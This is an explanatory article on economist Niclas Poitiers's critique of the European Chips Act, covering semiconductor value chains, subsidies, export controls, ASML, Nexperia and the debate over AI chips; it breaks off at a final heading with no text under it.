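# Niclas Poitiers's critique of the European Chips Act

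## The European Chips Act and the case for it

Niclas Poitiers, an economist at the Brussels economic policy think tank Bruegel, has criticised the European Union's semiconductor policy since 2021. His main target is the European Chips Act, a 2023 law meant to enlarge the EU's chip industry. He argues that the Act steers public money towards factories for the most advanced chips, which European industry hardly uses and a handful of Asian and American firms compete to make. He would spend the money on chip design, research, and the equipment and materials that chipmakers need, where other countries already depend on Europe or could come to depend on it.

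Poitiers joined the think tank in September 2019, according to Bruegel, and works on international trade, value chains and industrial policy. He wrote most of his work on chips with Pauline Weil, then a research assistant there. Their *A new direction for the European Union’s half-hearted semiconductor strategy* (2021) came out in July, seven months before the Commission proposed the Act. In a January 2022 post, they called IPCEIs, an older EU scheme for industrial subsidies, opaque and ill-defined. They assessed the Act itself that summer in Bruegel's *Is the EU Chips Act the right approach?* (2022), published on 2 June, and *Fishing for Chips* (2022), a paper for the French institute Ifri published on 8 July. Poitiers returned to the subject with Tillman Schenk in Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026), dated 13 May, three weeks before the Commission proposed to replace the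 Act.

### How a chip is made, and where Europe stands

A semiconductor, or chip, is a piece of material, usually silicon, that carries an electronic circuit. Some chips compute, while others store data, sense or control power. The industry grades its manufacturing processes by "node", a figure in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller node packs more transistors, the switches of the circuit, into the same area, which makes the chip faster and more energy-efficient. The figure no longer measures any physical part of the chip and is mostly a marketing label for density. Leading-edge chips, which the Commission in 2022 took to mean 7 nm and below, go into smartphones, computers and data centres. Cars and industrial machines use large numbers of mature chips, which are made with older processes.

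Production starts with design, when engineers decide what the chip will do, which components it needs and how to lay them out. They use specialised software, a market in which American companies make about 70 percent of sales, and license ready-made blocks of circuitry from firms such as Britain's Arm. *A Chips Act for Europe*, a 2022 European Commission staff working document, estimates that a complex chip can cost around €1 billion to design and develop. Poitiers and Weil reported that American firms such as Qualcomm and Nvidia held 65 percent of the design market in 2019, followed by Taiwanese and then Chinese firms, while European firms held 2 percent. Those shares cover only "fabless" companies, which design chips and leave the manufacturing to others. They omit firms that do both, such as Intel or Germany's Infineon.

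The next step is fabrication, in which a factory, or fab, builds the circuits on a silicon wafer. This takes up to 1,500 process steps, nearly 500 specialised chemicals and more than 50 types of equipment. The lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto the wafer, determine the smallest node a fab can reach. Few companies can afford a modern fab, which can cost €20 billion, so many designers use foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. At the end of 2020, Taiwan's TSMC had 55 percent of foundry revenue and South Korea's Samsung had 16 percent. Only these two companies could produce chips at 5 nm and below.

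In the last step, assembly, firms cut the wafer into individual chips, package them and test them. It needs more labour than the other steps and earns thinner margins. Taiwanese firms have about half of this market and Chinese firms almost a fifth. Getting from first wafer to tested chip can take more than six months, so the industry plans far ahead and adapts slowly.

Europe's position in this value chain was uneven. In 2021 the EU had about 10 percent of world chip revenue and no leading-edge fab. Roughly half of its capacity made chips at 180 nm and above, and Intel's Irish plant, at 14 nm, was the only one below 20 nm. European Commission staff put the EU's share of fabless design at under 1 percent, lower than Poitiers and Weil's figure and down from 4 percent in 2010. But European chipmakers, led by NXP and Infineon, supplied about 40 percent of the world market for car chips and 20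 percent of that for industrial chips. Belgium has IMEC, which Poitiers and Weil call the world's leading chip research centre. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to produce leading-edge chips, so TSMC and Samsung, on which European buyers of advanced chips depend, themselves depend on ASML.

### The shortage and the 20 percent target

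Few European politicians paid attention to any of this until the shortage of 2020 to 2022. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in the first half of 2020 because they expected a slump. The foundries gave the freed capacity to makers of computers and other IT equipment, for which demand soared as people worked and studied at home. When car sales recovered late that year, TSMC was running at full capacity and had little reason to prioritise the car industry, which provided 3 percent of its revenue. American sanctions against SMIC, China's largest foundry, pushed more orders towards TSMC. A fire at a Renesas fab in Japan and ice storms in Texas then halted production elsewhere.

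Carmakers sometimes waited a year or more for chips, and they shut plants and laid off workers. *A Chips Act for Europe* (2022), the communication that set out the European Commission's strategy, cites an estimate that the shortage kept the industry from building 11.3 million cars worldwide in 2021. German output that year was 34 percent below its 2019 level. The missing parts were largely mature chips rather than leading-edge ones. The staff document lists microcontrollers at 40 to 250 nm and analogue chips at 40 to 800 nm.

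The 20 percent target predates signs of a global chip shortage, though people often attribute it to the shortage. Jan-Peter Kleinhans's 2024 paper for interface, *The Missing Strategy in Europe's Chip Ambitions*, traces the target to a July 2020 speech by Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market. Breton called for Europe to make processors at 2 to 3 nm and to reach 20 percent of world capacity by value. A month earlier, members of the US Congress had introduced a bill to subsidise American chipmaking. The joint declaration on chips that 22 European governments signed that December left the figure out. The Commission brought it back in March 2021 in its Digital Compass, a list of goals for 2030, which calls for at least 20 percent of world production by value in "cutting-edge and sustainable semiconductors".

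Read literally, that target is for leading-edge chips, of which the EU made none. Yet the Commission's staff spoke of "doubling" Europe's share, which makes sense only if the starting point is Europe's 10 percent share of all chips. The two readings imply quite different amounts of new leading-edge capacity, and the Commission never firmly chose between them.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a Chips Act in September 2021. According to Kleinhans, writing for interface, Breton's department drafted most of it with unusually little input from the rest of the Commission because it wanted to match the American bill in timing and size. The Commission presented the proposal on 8 February 2022. Citing urgency, it skipped the impact assessment, the study of costs and alternatives that normally accompanies a major EU bill, and issued a staff working document in May 2022 instead.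 The EU adopted Regulation 2023/1781 on 13 September 2023, and it entered into force on 21 September, according to Lotito's *The European Chips Act*, a 2026 briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

### The three pillars

The first pillar, the Chips for Europe Initiative, supports research and its transfer to industry. It pays for pilot lines, which are small production lines where companies and institutes can test a new process before anyone builds a factory for it. The proposal included one for nodes below 2 nm, one for an energy-saving technology called FDSOI, and one for advanced packaging. The pillar also includes a shared online platform for chip design, competence centres around the Union, work on quantum chips, and a Chips Fund that invests in young companies.

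The second pillar covers factory subsidies, which needed a new rule. EU law forbids national governments from subsidising companies (state aid) without the Commission's approval. For chips, the established route to approval was the Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), in which several governments jointly fund industrial research and innovation. IPCEI projects must go beyond the global state of the art, and the aid can fund development up to the first industrial use of a result, but not mass production. A European fab for 5 nm chips would fail both conditions, since TSMC and Samsung already made such chips in volume.

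Under the first-of-a-kind rule, a facility therefore qualifies if its technology goes beyond what exists in the EU, even if it already exists elsewhere. The advance can be in its node, its wafer material or, for example, its energy performance. Governments may then cover up to 100 percent of the "funding gap", the shortfall that would otherwise keep the company from building in Europe. The company has to prove that gap by comparing its European costs with realistic alternatives elsewhere. Qualifying plants also get faster permits and priority access to the pilot lines. They can be "open EU foundries", which reserve much of their capacity for other firms' designs, or "integrated production facilities", which make their owners' own chips. Poitiers and Weil saw this exemption, written for a single purpose, as the Act's biggest shift in EU industrial policy.

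The third pillar deals with shortages. It set up the European Semiconductor Board, in which national governments and the Commission monitor the supply chain. In a crisis, the Commission can demand information from companies and oblige subsidised plants to fill priority orders first. The 2022 plans also included joint purchasing of chips and export controls, tools the EU had used for vaccines and medical goods during the pandemic.

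The Commission put the whole package at €43 billion up to 2030. In its communication, it defined this as public investment plus the equity that public support would draw in, and expected long-term private investment of a similar size on top. In other statements, it described the €43 billion as public and private money together. In July 2022, Poitiers and Weil found it unclear how the Commission had arrived at the number.

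The first pillar accounts for €11 billion of the €43 billion, and the Chips Fund was to add at least €2 billion. According to Bruegel's June 2022 post, only €3.3 billion of the €11 billion was EU money. The Commission redirected it from two existing programmes, Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, and some of it was already meant for chips. National governments and companies were to supply the rest. In the same post, Bruegel expected IPCEI aid to be the largest item of public spending, but in *Europe’s promised semiconductor subsidies need to be better targeted* (October 2022) it expected factory subsidies to account for most of the €43 billion. Either way, the money would come from national budgets. The German government reportedly offered €6.8 billion for a single Intel fab in Magdeburg, which Intel later cancelled. That was about twice what the EU itself had put into the research pillar.

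### The Commission's case

The case for the Act starts with Europe's dependence on foreign chipmakers. Two companies, one in Taiwan and one in South Korea, made all of the world's most advanced chips, and a war, an earthquake or an export ban could cut Europe off from them. Some European industries held stocks that would last only a few weeks. According to the staff document, the value chain has more than 50 points where a single failure could have wide effects. The risk of depending on the two foundries is hard to dispute, but not all of the document's examples support building fabs. Two Ukrainian companies that supplied about half of the world's semiconductor-grade neon stopped work after Russia's invasion in 2022, and a new fab in Germany would have needed neon too.

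The communication also lists other governments' support for the chip industry: $52 billion in the American bill, an estimated $150 billion from China over a decade, $8 billion newly announced in Japan, and South Korean tax breaks for some $450 billion of private investment. The Commission expected the world market to double by 2030 and warned that without rapid investment Europe's share would fall below 5 percent. If Europe's production stayed flat while the market doubled, its share would fall from 10 percent to 5. Doubling its share would require four times the production, as the Commission accepted.

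European Commission staff thought European companies could not do this alone. Firms headquartered in the EU accounted for less than 4 percent of the industry's global capital spending. Together they invested around €6 billion a year, while one advanced fab could cost €20 billion and TSMC planned to spend $28 billion in 2021. Such investments take years to pay off and sometimes never do. The Commission believed no private investor would take that risk in Europe while other governments were subsidizing such investments elsewhere.

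The problem for smaller companies was a scarcity of risk capital. A hardware start-up needs far more money than a software firm to turn a working prototype into a product, and European venture funds were reluctant to provide it. According to the staff document, about a quarter of the world's quantum technology companies were in the EU, but they received less than 5 percent of the funding.

The Commission also blamed poor coordination. Governments had no common mechanism for steering their efforts on semiconductors, and during the shortage some announced they would act alone. The Commission's 2013 plan to double the value of EU chip production by 2020 had already shown the risk of this, as Europe's share kept falling. According to the staff document, the plan failed because companies steered the research money towards their short-term interests, nobody tracked progress towards the targets,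 and chip design received too little attention. Poitiers and Weil had made a similar point about chip design a year earlier.

The Commission's forecast of demand is the part of its case most relevant to Poitiers's critique. European chipmakers had concentrated on markets that, according to the Commission's communication, "do not yet require" leading-edge nodes. But the Commission predicted that growth would come mainly from chips below 10 nm, as artificial intelligence moved out of data centres and into cars, factory machines and medical devices, industries in which Europe is strong. Fabs take years to build, so by this reasoning Europe would start too late if it waited for its own industries to place orders.

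## Poitiers and Weil's objections to the target and the factory subsidies

Poitiers and Weil disputed much of this case, some of it before the Commission had made it. Their July 2021 paper objected to the 20 percent target and the subsidy plans of that time. In 2022 they applied the same reasoning to the Act and also objected to its crisis powers.

### An unclear target with too little money behind it

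In 2021 Poitiers and Weil objected that the 20 percent target was ambiguous. The Commission had defined high-end chips as those between 2 and 5 nm, but it used Europe's share of all chips as its starting point. A target for high-end chips would require different factories from a target for all chips. New plants for car chips, for example, would raise Europe's share of all chips but not its share of high-end chips.

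The 2022 proposal was somewhat clearer. According to *Chips Act*, an analysis by the Freiburg think tank cep, the goal now covered all chip production, with a focus on chips below 10 nm and especially below 2 nm.

"Half-hearted" in the 2021 paper's title refers to the EU setting itself a goal to match American and Chinese ambitions without the money or the powers to reach it. The EU has no tax revenue of its own to spend on subsidies, so its main tool was to let national governments pay them. By then it had allowed €1.7 billion of such aid for microelectronics. The Commission hoped for €20 to €30 billion of public and private investment, with no guarantee that the private part would come. The Biden administration was planning $50 billion of public money alone, and China $170 billion over ten years. National governments also decided whether to block foreign takeovers of chip companies, and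 nine of the 27 had no procedure for screening them.

Poitiers and Weil preferred that the EU drop its goal of winning a share of high-end production rather than spend what it would take to reach it. They wrote that the goal would require far more public support, and that providing it would be unwise because a subsidy war would waste money and could break up a highly specialised industry. The word "half-hearted" in their title sounds like a call for more effort, but it covers only their complaint that support was too small for the goal. The Commission could answer that complaint by spending more, and did so seven months later, with its €43 billion headline figure and a new rule for factory aid. From then on, Poitiers and Weil objected mainly that the EU was joining a global subsidy race. The older complaint still partly applied, since most of the money had to come from national budgets and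 companies.

### Who would buy the chips

Even with enough money, Europe would have had few customers for leading-edge chips. Most chips go to makers of phones, computers and other IT goods, and few of those companies are European. Poitiers and Weil noted that carmakers accounted for only 8 percent of world chip sales. In 2019 people bought 75 million cars, compared with 1.5 billion smartphones. The EU took 9 percent of the world's chip imports and Asia 81 percent.

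Some of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A car contains hundreds of chips, so comparing the number of cars with the number of phones understates the car industry's importance as a chip buyer. Import figures leave out the chips that Europe makes for itself and those that arrive inside finished phones and servers. By another measure in the same paper, Europe accounted for 14 percent of the end use of chips in 2017.

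The stronger evidence concerns the type of chip Europe uses. According to the Centre for European Reform's *The EU should abandon chip nationalism* (2022), more than three-quarters of Europe's chip demand came from carmakers, industrial firms and makers of telecoms network equipment. All of them rely far more on mature chips than on leading-edge ones. South Korea and the United States had advanced fabs at home, but their carmakers also ran short of chips during the shortage, as Bruegel's *Europe doesn't need a 'Mega-Fab'* points out. Hyundai, General Motors and Ford had all cut or stopped production by April 2021. A leading-edge fab in Germany would probably not have helped Volkswagen much either.

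The Commission answered that demand would come as artificial intelligence spread into cars and machines. Poitiers and Weil partly agreed, expecting chips to become a core part of cars, particularly if cars became self-driving. Their history of the industry also shows that a country can build fabs without a large home market. In the 1980s Taiwan's government made state-of-the-art foundries an explicit aim, and by 2019 TSMC's two largest customers were Apple and Huawei, neither of them Taiwanese.

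But a foundry has to win contracts from chip designers before it builds, and Europe had few designers. In their Ifri paper, Poitiers and Weil add that makers of advanced chips benefit from being close to their main users, Asia's electronics manufacturers. A European fab could rely on exports, but it would start at a disadvantage.

Poitiers and Weil found geopolitical leverage a more convincing motive for the Act than economics because there was so little demand in Europe, but they doubted the Act would provide that leverage. In their June 2022 post for Bruegel, they wrote that the Commission had not explained how a modest share of the market, at best, would give Europe more influence.

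### Three companies and many bidders

In 2022 TSMC, Samsung and Intel were the only companies making leading-edge processors and other logic chips, and Intel and Samsung had not yet mastered the newest generation. Any government that wanted a leading-edge fab had to court the same three companies, which gave them enormous bargaining power. They were not short of money, since they were already investing tens of billions of dollars a year.

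Intel's planned plant in Magdeburg is an example. Under the 2022 plan, it was to cost €17 billion, of which the German government would pay €6.8 billion, or 40 percent. In an October 2022 article for Bruegel, written with the economist Alicia García-Herrero rather than with Weil, Poitiers compared this aid with the EU's own research money, which was about half as much. Intel was also weaker than TSMC and Samsung. It was a generation behind them, and a US government commission had concluded in 2021 that it would not catch up in the medium term, so Germany was backing a company that might not reach the frontier the Act was aiming for.

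Poitiers and Weil's figure for the subsidy race as a whole is less reliable. Citing the Commission, they put the support announced by the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU at $721 billion, or 0.9 percent of world GDP in 2020. The Commission's figures for everyone except South Korea total only about $260 billion. Most of the $721 billion therefore seems to be the $450 billion in private investment that South Korea hoped to attract through tax breaks. A later estimate of public money is lower, but still large enough to count as a subsidy race. Patrignani, Savini Zangrandi and Schiavone (2025), in *Between sanctions and subsidies*, a Bank of Italy paper, expect these five and Taiwan to provide over $400 billion over five to ten years.

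The more governments subsidise the same thing, the less each can expect to earn from it. CEPS (2022), another Brussels think tank, made this argument two days after the Commission presented the Act. Some subsidies also go to plants that never work. Bruegel's *Lessons for Europe from China's quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (2022), by García-Herrero and Weil, describes a company in Wuhan that received $1.2 billion from a district government to make 7 and 14 nm chips. The company missed a payment in 2019, and the project was abandoned in 2021.

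A government might still accept a loss for the sake of security. Maria Demertzis, then Bruegel's deputy director, took this view in Bruegel's *The critical importance of chips* (2022), which appeared on the same day as García-Herrero and Poitiers's article. She compared chips to energy, where Europe had just learned the danger of relying on Russia, and wrote that the importance of chips "justifies self-reliance". She too worried that the subsidies would distort markets. García-Herrero and Weil noted that Taiwan made about 80 percent of chips at 7 nm and below, and thought this alone called for public money, alliances with other producers, or both. Seen this way, a fab's losses in normal years are like an insurance premium.

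In 2021 Poitiers and Weil saw little risk that Europe would run out of phones or computers, but they worried about chips for cars and machines, which are mostly mature ones. They also expected American subsidies to spread advanced production beyond East Asia at no cost to Europe, though they admitted that the US government might put American customers first. They probably dismissed the risk to phones and computers too quickly. A war over Taiwan would cut off new servers and phones everywhere at once, and European companies need them as much as anyone. But one or two European fabs would replace only a small part of the lost supply, and their wafers would still need assembly, which Taiwanese and Chinese firms dominate. The security argument is therefore a good reason to reduce the world's dependence on Taiwan, but a weaker reason to pay for a fab in Magdeburg.

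### Overcapacity

Since 1990 chip sales have fallen every four to five years, for 12 to 15 months each time. Industry revenue dropped by 12 percent in 2019, just before the shortage. Poitiers and Weil say a foundry takes about two years to build and at least four more to break even. A foundry planned at the height of a shortage will therefore probably meet a slump before it breaks even. They feared that governments and companies, all reacting to the same shortage, would build too much at once. There were already signs of this in mid-2022, when forecasters expected the price of some memory chips to fall by 16 percent that year, while carmakers were still waiting for other chips.

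Memory chips, however, are close to a commodity, while foundries make advanced logic chips to each customer's specifications. Falling memory prices are therefore weak evidence about the fabs the Act was trying to attract. The Commission expected the whole market to double by 2030. Poitiers and Weil accepted that the risk varied between types of chip, and García-Herrero and Poitiers expected the glut to be in chips that are easy to reproduce.

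In June 2022 Poitiers and Weil wrote that more capacity for lower-end chips would help the car industry more than advanced fabs would. This is in tension with Poitiers's later position, since by October he was warning against spending on chips that are easy to copy, as many lower-end chips are. Hancké and Garcia Calvo (2022), in *Mister Chips goes to Brussels*, compare the Act with earlier European efforts in aerospace, biotechnology and computers, and also advise against investing in the manufacture of mature chips. If European industry does not need advanced chips and the world will soon have too many simple ones, there is little left to subsidise except perhaps specialised chips that are hard to copy.

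### The crisis powers

Poitiers and Weil thought the pandemic was a poor model for the Act's crisis powers. One vaccine dose can replace another, but a foundry makes an advanced chip for a particular customer, and no one else can use it. Production can take up to 26 weeks, and a fab cannot quickly switch to a different chip. They also objected to joint purchasing. Governments account for 1 percent of world demand for chips, so the Commission would mostly be buying for private companies. It would have to choose which companies to help and would make the shortage worse for the others. They thought companies should protect themselves by keeping larger stocks.

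The 26 weeks matter less than they seem to, because the shortage lasted about two years, long enough for a plant to move an urgent order to the front of the queue. But the plant must make the kind of chip that is missing, and a leading-edge fab could not have supplied the microcontrollers at 40 nm and above that carmakers were waiting for. The power to set priorities would therefore have been most useful in subsidised plants for mature chips, which were not the Act's main concern.

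Poitiers and Weil objected to export controls, arguing that export bans had not caused the shortage and would probably have made it worse. Countries that restricted chip exports had targeted China and Russia, not Europe. The EU depends on imported chips, so it would lose more than most if others copied its controls.

Commission officials saw the controls as a deterrent. One told Fortune reporter Hetzner (2022) that the US had kept up supplies during the vaccine rollout only after the EU threatened to withhold raw materials that American producers needed. The official said the EU would use such controls only as a last resort. The threat is credible for products that others depend on Europe for, such as ASML's machines, but much less so for advanced chips, which Europe did not make.

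### How governments hand out the money

Poitiers and Weil had doubts about Europe's subsidy procedures before the Commission proposed the Act. In January 2022, they examined the IPCEI scheme in *Opaque and ill-defined*, published by Bruegel. The scheme's rules did not clearly define how to calculate a project's funding gap, and the Commission did not publish the results. It had published its decision on only one of the three research IPCEIs it had approved. Fourteen EU countries had never taken part in any IPCEI. The French-Italian chipmaker STMicroelectronics was due to receive between 35 and 46 percent of the budget for the microelectronics IPCEI.

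Poitiers and Weil suspected that governments were also using the scheme to compete for factories. Germany had offered the American carmaker Tesla €1.1 billion to make cars and batteries there. Tesla built its factory and then withdrew its application for the aid, which suggests it could manage without it.

Poitiers and Weil expected the Act to make this competition worse. National budgets paid for the factory aid, so García-Herrero and Poitiers were not surprised that Germany, which they called the EU's richest member, announced the first large plant. They warned that poorer countries could be left behind.

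Schmitz, Seidl and Wuttke (2025) published the fullest reply to the IPCEI critique three years later, in *The costs of conditionality*. They interviewed 18 officials and company representatives and called the charge of lax governance misleading. One company had to answer five rounds of questions from the Commission, 60 to 70 pages in all. Another threw away a batch of good chips because it could have lost its funding by selling them. A project could take four to five years from the first idea to the last payment. In their account, Tesla left because the Commission demanded innovation beyond the global state of the art.

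But they confirm that the scheme favours rich countries and large companies. German companies took part in nine of the ten IPCEIs approved by then, while smaller firms dropped out because they could not handle the paperwork. Poitiers and Weil had asked for stricter criteria as well as more transparency, but stricter criteria would mean more paperwork and could deepen the bias they complained about. Publishing the decisions and calculations would increase transparency without that risk.

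The same research partly supports Poitiers and Weil's criticism of the Act itself. An IPCEI needs at least four countries, while the Act allows a single government to subsidise a single plant. Schmitz and colleagues write that, by the standards of the Commission's own competition department, such aid is more likely to distort the market.

Poitiers and Weil also criticised the Commission's haste. It had skipped the impact assessment and wanted quick decisions on individual subsidies too. The staff document it issued in place of the assessment contains a great deal of analysis, but it came three months after the proposal, too late to shape it. When the Commission proposed to replace the Act in June 2026, it attached an *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

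Poitiers and Weil are only partly right that the Commission had not said which market failure it wanted to correct. Three weeks earlier, the staff document had described a shortage of risk capital for start-ups and a lack of coordination between governments. The capital shortage is a market failure in the economic sense, but it justifies the research pillar and the Chips Fund rather than the factory aid. The Commission defended the factory aid on the grounds that other governments were paying for fabs elsewhere, which is more a reason to respond to foreign subsidies than evidence of a market failure.

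A better argument for the subsidies would have been that companies left to themselves will spend too little on secure supplies, because a carmaker that buys from the cheapest supplier does not bear the full cost to the economy when that supplier fails. This could justify public support for a fab, especially one that makes the chips European industry uses. But Schmitz and colleagues show that the Commission has stretched the idea of market failure to cover geopolitical aims. Three of its competition officials have argued that any industrial policy can be described as correcting a market failure, even one with a political goal such as strategic autonomy. If they are right, identifying a market failure is not enough to distinguish a good subsidy from a bad one.

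## The strategy Poitiers proposes instead

Poitiers proposed most of his alternative to the Chips Act before the Act existed. In their July 2021 paper, Poitiers and Weil wrote that the EU's most important goal, a secure supply of chips for its industry, did not require production in the EU. If a drought or a regional conflict stops the fabs in one country, buyers can turn to those in another. Europe could "free ride" on the fabs that American subsidies would pay for. By January 2025, the US Commerce Department had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans, according to Bruegel.

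Extra fabs do not help, however, if one country controls something that all of them need. Poitiers and Weil's example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. The United States accounted for only 5 percent of China's chip imports, but chip designers around the world depended on software from three US-based firms, and TSMC used American technology in its fabs. When Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped supplying the company, which had brought it more than $5 billion the year before. A European company could be cut off in the same way if Europe fell out with Washington, and a fab in Germany that ran on American technology would not protect it.

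Poitiers and Weil therefore wanted the EU to protect its near-monopolies from foreign takeovers and the transfer of their technology abroad. They named ASML and two German companies that supply critical parts for its machines, Zeiss and Trumpf. They also wanted the EU to fund research in chip design and design software, where American firms dominated. Both need far less capital than fabs, which suits the EU's small budget. A design company can also specialise in chips for a single use, while a foundry costs so much that it needs orders from many markets.

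More European design companies would earn Europe a larger share of the industry's revenue, but as long as they use American software, the US government can still cut them off from it. Only competitive design software from outside the United States would weaken US sanctions power, and Poitiers and Weil did not estimate what developing it would cost or how long it would take.

They also wanted the EU, rather than national governments, to make more of the decisions on takeovers, technology transfers and subsidies. In 2022 they also called for coordinating chip subsidies with partner countries. Coordination is the obvious remedy for a subsidy race, but it is fragile because each government would still gain by offering a little more than it had agreed to.

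### Indispensability

In May 2026 Poitiers and Schenk made leverage the core of the strategy, which they called "sovereignty through indispensability". This means controlling "inputs, capabilities or chokepoints that other players cannot route around". The United States had been using export controls to slow China's AI development since October 2022, and Europe held some of the chokepoints this policy depended on.

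They expect the strategy to work in three ways. First, whoever holds a chokepoint gains influence over what others do. For example, American controls on lithography machines for China work only if the Dutch government cooperates. Second, the holder can threaten to retaliate if another country uses its own chokepoint. Third, countries that depend on European supplies have a commercial interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied.

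Taiwan, which Poitiers and Weil described in 2021, shows the benefits and risks of being indispensable to other countries. During the chip shortage, its government used TSMC as leverage when it asked Germany for help getting COVID-19 vaccines. Some observers also believed that the world's need for TSMC's plants helped protect the island from invasion. But the same dependence exposed Taiwan to foreign pressure and gave the United States and others a reason to pay for fabs elsewhere.

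Poitiers and Schenk want a detailed map of the industry to guide funding decisions. It would show which chokepoints Europe must defend, which of its strengths could become new ones, and which dependencies it needs to reduce. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) sets out a test for subsidies based on this idea. Under the test, projects should lose priority unless they extend a European chokepoint, build a plausible new one or weaken a foreign chokepoint over Europe.

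This test is stricter than the first-of-a-kind rule, which mainly requires a technology to be new to the EU. A leading-edge fab in Germany could still pass, because it would reduce Europe's dependence on TSMC. Poitiers and Schenk reject such fabs because they consider them unrealistic in the near future, a judgement about cost and feasibility that is not part of the test.

The plan also needs people to carry it out. The European Semiconductor Board watches for shortages but does not coordinate industrial policy, the Commission has no mandate to coordinate it, and few national officials work only on chips. Poitiers and Schenk would use the mapping to choose new chokepoints and do not name any themselves. The 2021 paper was more concrete, calling for funding for design and software.

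### ASML and the control of exports

ASML gives Europe more leverage than any other company in the industry does, and it draws the most pressure. In 2018 the United States began campaigning to limit ASML's sales to China. In 2021 the Dutch government licensed the company to sell some equipment to SMIC, but not its most advanced machines. By spring 2026 the US Congress was considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would bar ASML from selling any lithography system to China. China accounted for 33 percent of ASML's sales in 2025.

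Washington has repeatedly had to negotiate with The Hague, so the chokepoint gives the Dutch a say. But a complete ban would weaken the chokepoint, because ASML would lose income that helps pay for its research and China would have a stronger reason to develop its own machines. Poitiers and Weil observed in 2021 that American restrictions were pushing Beijing to invest in self-reliance. They expected this to take years, but the chokepoint may not last if governments use it often.

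The ASML dispute is also relevant to free riding. In late 2020 European executives and diplomats complained that the US government let some American firms sell to Huawei and SMIC while the restrictions kept European competitors out. A government that favours its own companies in export licensing might also favour them when chips are scarce. Poitiers and Weil saw this risk, so they wanted Europe to have leverage as well as suppliers.

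The EU's Dual-Use Regulation sets common rules for exporting goods with both civilian and military uses, including chips and the machines that make them, but national governments make the decisions. Schenk points out that the Netherlands alone therefore bears any retaliation over ASML, and he would pool the decisions at EU level so that member states share the consequences. In the joint paper, he and Poitiers are more cautious, because national intelligence services hold the necessary information and Brussels is often too far removed from the companies. They suggest a system like the EU's screening of foreign investment, in which governments share information, consult each other and receive opinions from the Commission but still decide for themselves.

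That compromise is more realistic, but it gives up much of what Schenk wants from pooling. If the Dutch government still signs the licences, the US and China can still pressure it. The compromise also falls short of the centralisation of foreign and trade policy tools that Poitiers and Weil called necessary in 2021.

Poitiers's interest in security export controls is compatible with his and Weil's opposition to the export controls in the Commission's 2022 plans, because the two serve different purposes. The 2022 controls would have kept chips in Europe during a shortage, whoever the foreign buyer was. Security controls keep particular technologies from particular countries or companies, often for years, to deny a rival a capability. They already exist, and Poitiers and Schenk want Europe to coordinate them, which does not have to mean tightening them. Both kinds of control risk retaliation.

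### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of mature chips based in the Netherlands, exposed Europe to that risk in 2025. That summer it began moving production know-how to China and placed outsized orders with a struggling Chinese firm, WingSkySemi. The Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets, and a Dutch court removed its Chinese-appointed chief executive. Beijing then blocked exports to the EU of Nexperia chips that are made as wafers in Hamburg and cut and packaged in Dongguan, in southern China. Europe's car industry panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention.

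Schenk rejects the conclusion that Europe needs a complete chip industry of its own, because in this case Europe already had the fab and China's leverage came from packaging, the last step. He is right that a fab alone does not secure supply, but the episode hardly shows that Europe should leave packaging to China. Packaging needs much less capital than a leading-edge fab, so backup capacity for the most important car chips might be a comparatively cheap way to weaken a foreign chokepoint, and it would also pass Schenk's own test.

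The case fits the 2021 advice on technology transfers better than the hope of deterrence. Europe had ASML throughout the dispute, and Beijing blocked the exports anyway. One likely reason is that the Netherlands was already withholding ASML's most advanced machines from China in support of American security policy, so Europe could not use them as leverage in its own dispute. The Netherlands could have threatened to stop sales of older machines, but at great cost to ASML.

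### The dispute over European AI chips

Artificial intelligence is the biggest challenge to Poitiers's argument that Europe has little use for leading-edge chips. In June 2026, the European Commission forecast in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legal text of Chips Act 2.0, that the world chip market would pass $1 trillion that year and reach $1.6 trillion by 2030. The European Parliament's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), a research briefing updated in late October, already gives forecasts of $1.51 trillion for 2026 and $1.91 trillion for 2027. It also gives a forecast that AI-related chips will make up more than 70 percent of the market by 2030. Poitiers and Schenk themselves think the surge in demand is unlikely to be cyclical.

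The Commission argues that Europe cannot depend almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nm. It expects new data centres, which it promotes through a separate cloud and AI bill, to create European demand for these chips. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, wants Europe to design and make both AI chips and mature chips. France, Poland, Austria and Lithuania have suggested that European production could soon meet part of the region's demand for advanced chips. A group of members of the European Parliament also asked for more investment in AI chips, according to IO+'s *European Parliament pushes for Chips Act 2.0*, though their letter was not a formal position of the Parliament.

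Poitiers and Schenk answer that money is only part of the problem. Leading-edge fabs rely on a dense network of suppliers that took decades to develop in Asia. They also rely on tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by running a process and cannot fully write down. Few people in the world have this knowledge, and Taiwan and South Korea have little strategic interest in sharing it. Even if Europe could make these chips, its customers might not pay the substantial extra cost.

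The point about knowledge is not decisive, because TSMC was already expanding in the United States and Japan in 2021, so a company will take its know-how abroad on the right terms. But TSMC would keep control of that know-how, and a TSMC fab in Europe would leave Europe dependent on the company. The price objection is harder to answer. The Commission calculates that slower permitting and design add about €625 million to the cost of a €20 billion fab in the EU. Faster permits could reduce that, but companies and other respondents told the Commission that building and running a fab also costs more in Europe.

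New data centres would not automatically bring orders to a European fab either, because their operators buy AI processors from companies such as Nvidia, which choose their own foundries. Respondents to the Commission's consultations listed weak demand from Europe's AI and cloud companies among the main obstacles to a European AI chip industry. A European fab would therefore need European chip designers as customers, or foreign ones willing to switch foundries. Funding design, as Poitiers and Weil advise, would be useful even to those who want the fab.

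Europe doesn't need a leading-edge fab to profit from the boom, either. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, notes in *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?* that AI servers also contain mature chips, and that the power grids behind them need power chips, which European firms make. It thinks future demand for AI chips is hard to predict, since later models may need fewer of them and high energy prices may limit data centres in Europe. Like Poitiers and Schenk, it would put the money into Europe's existing strengths.

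### What Chips Act 2.0 adopts and what it does not

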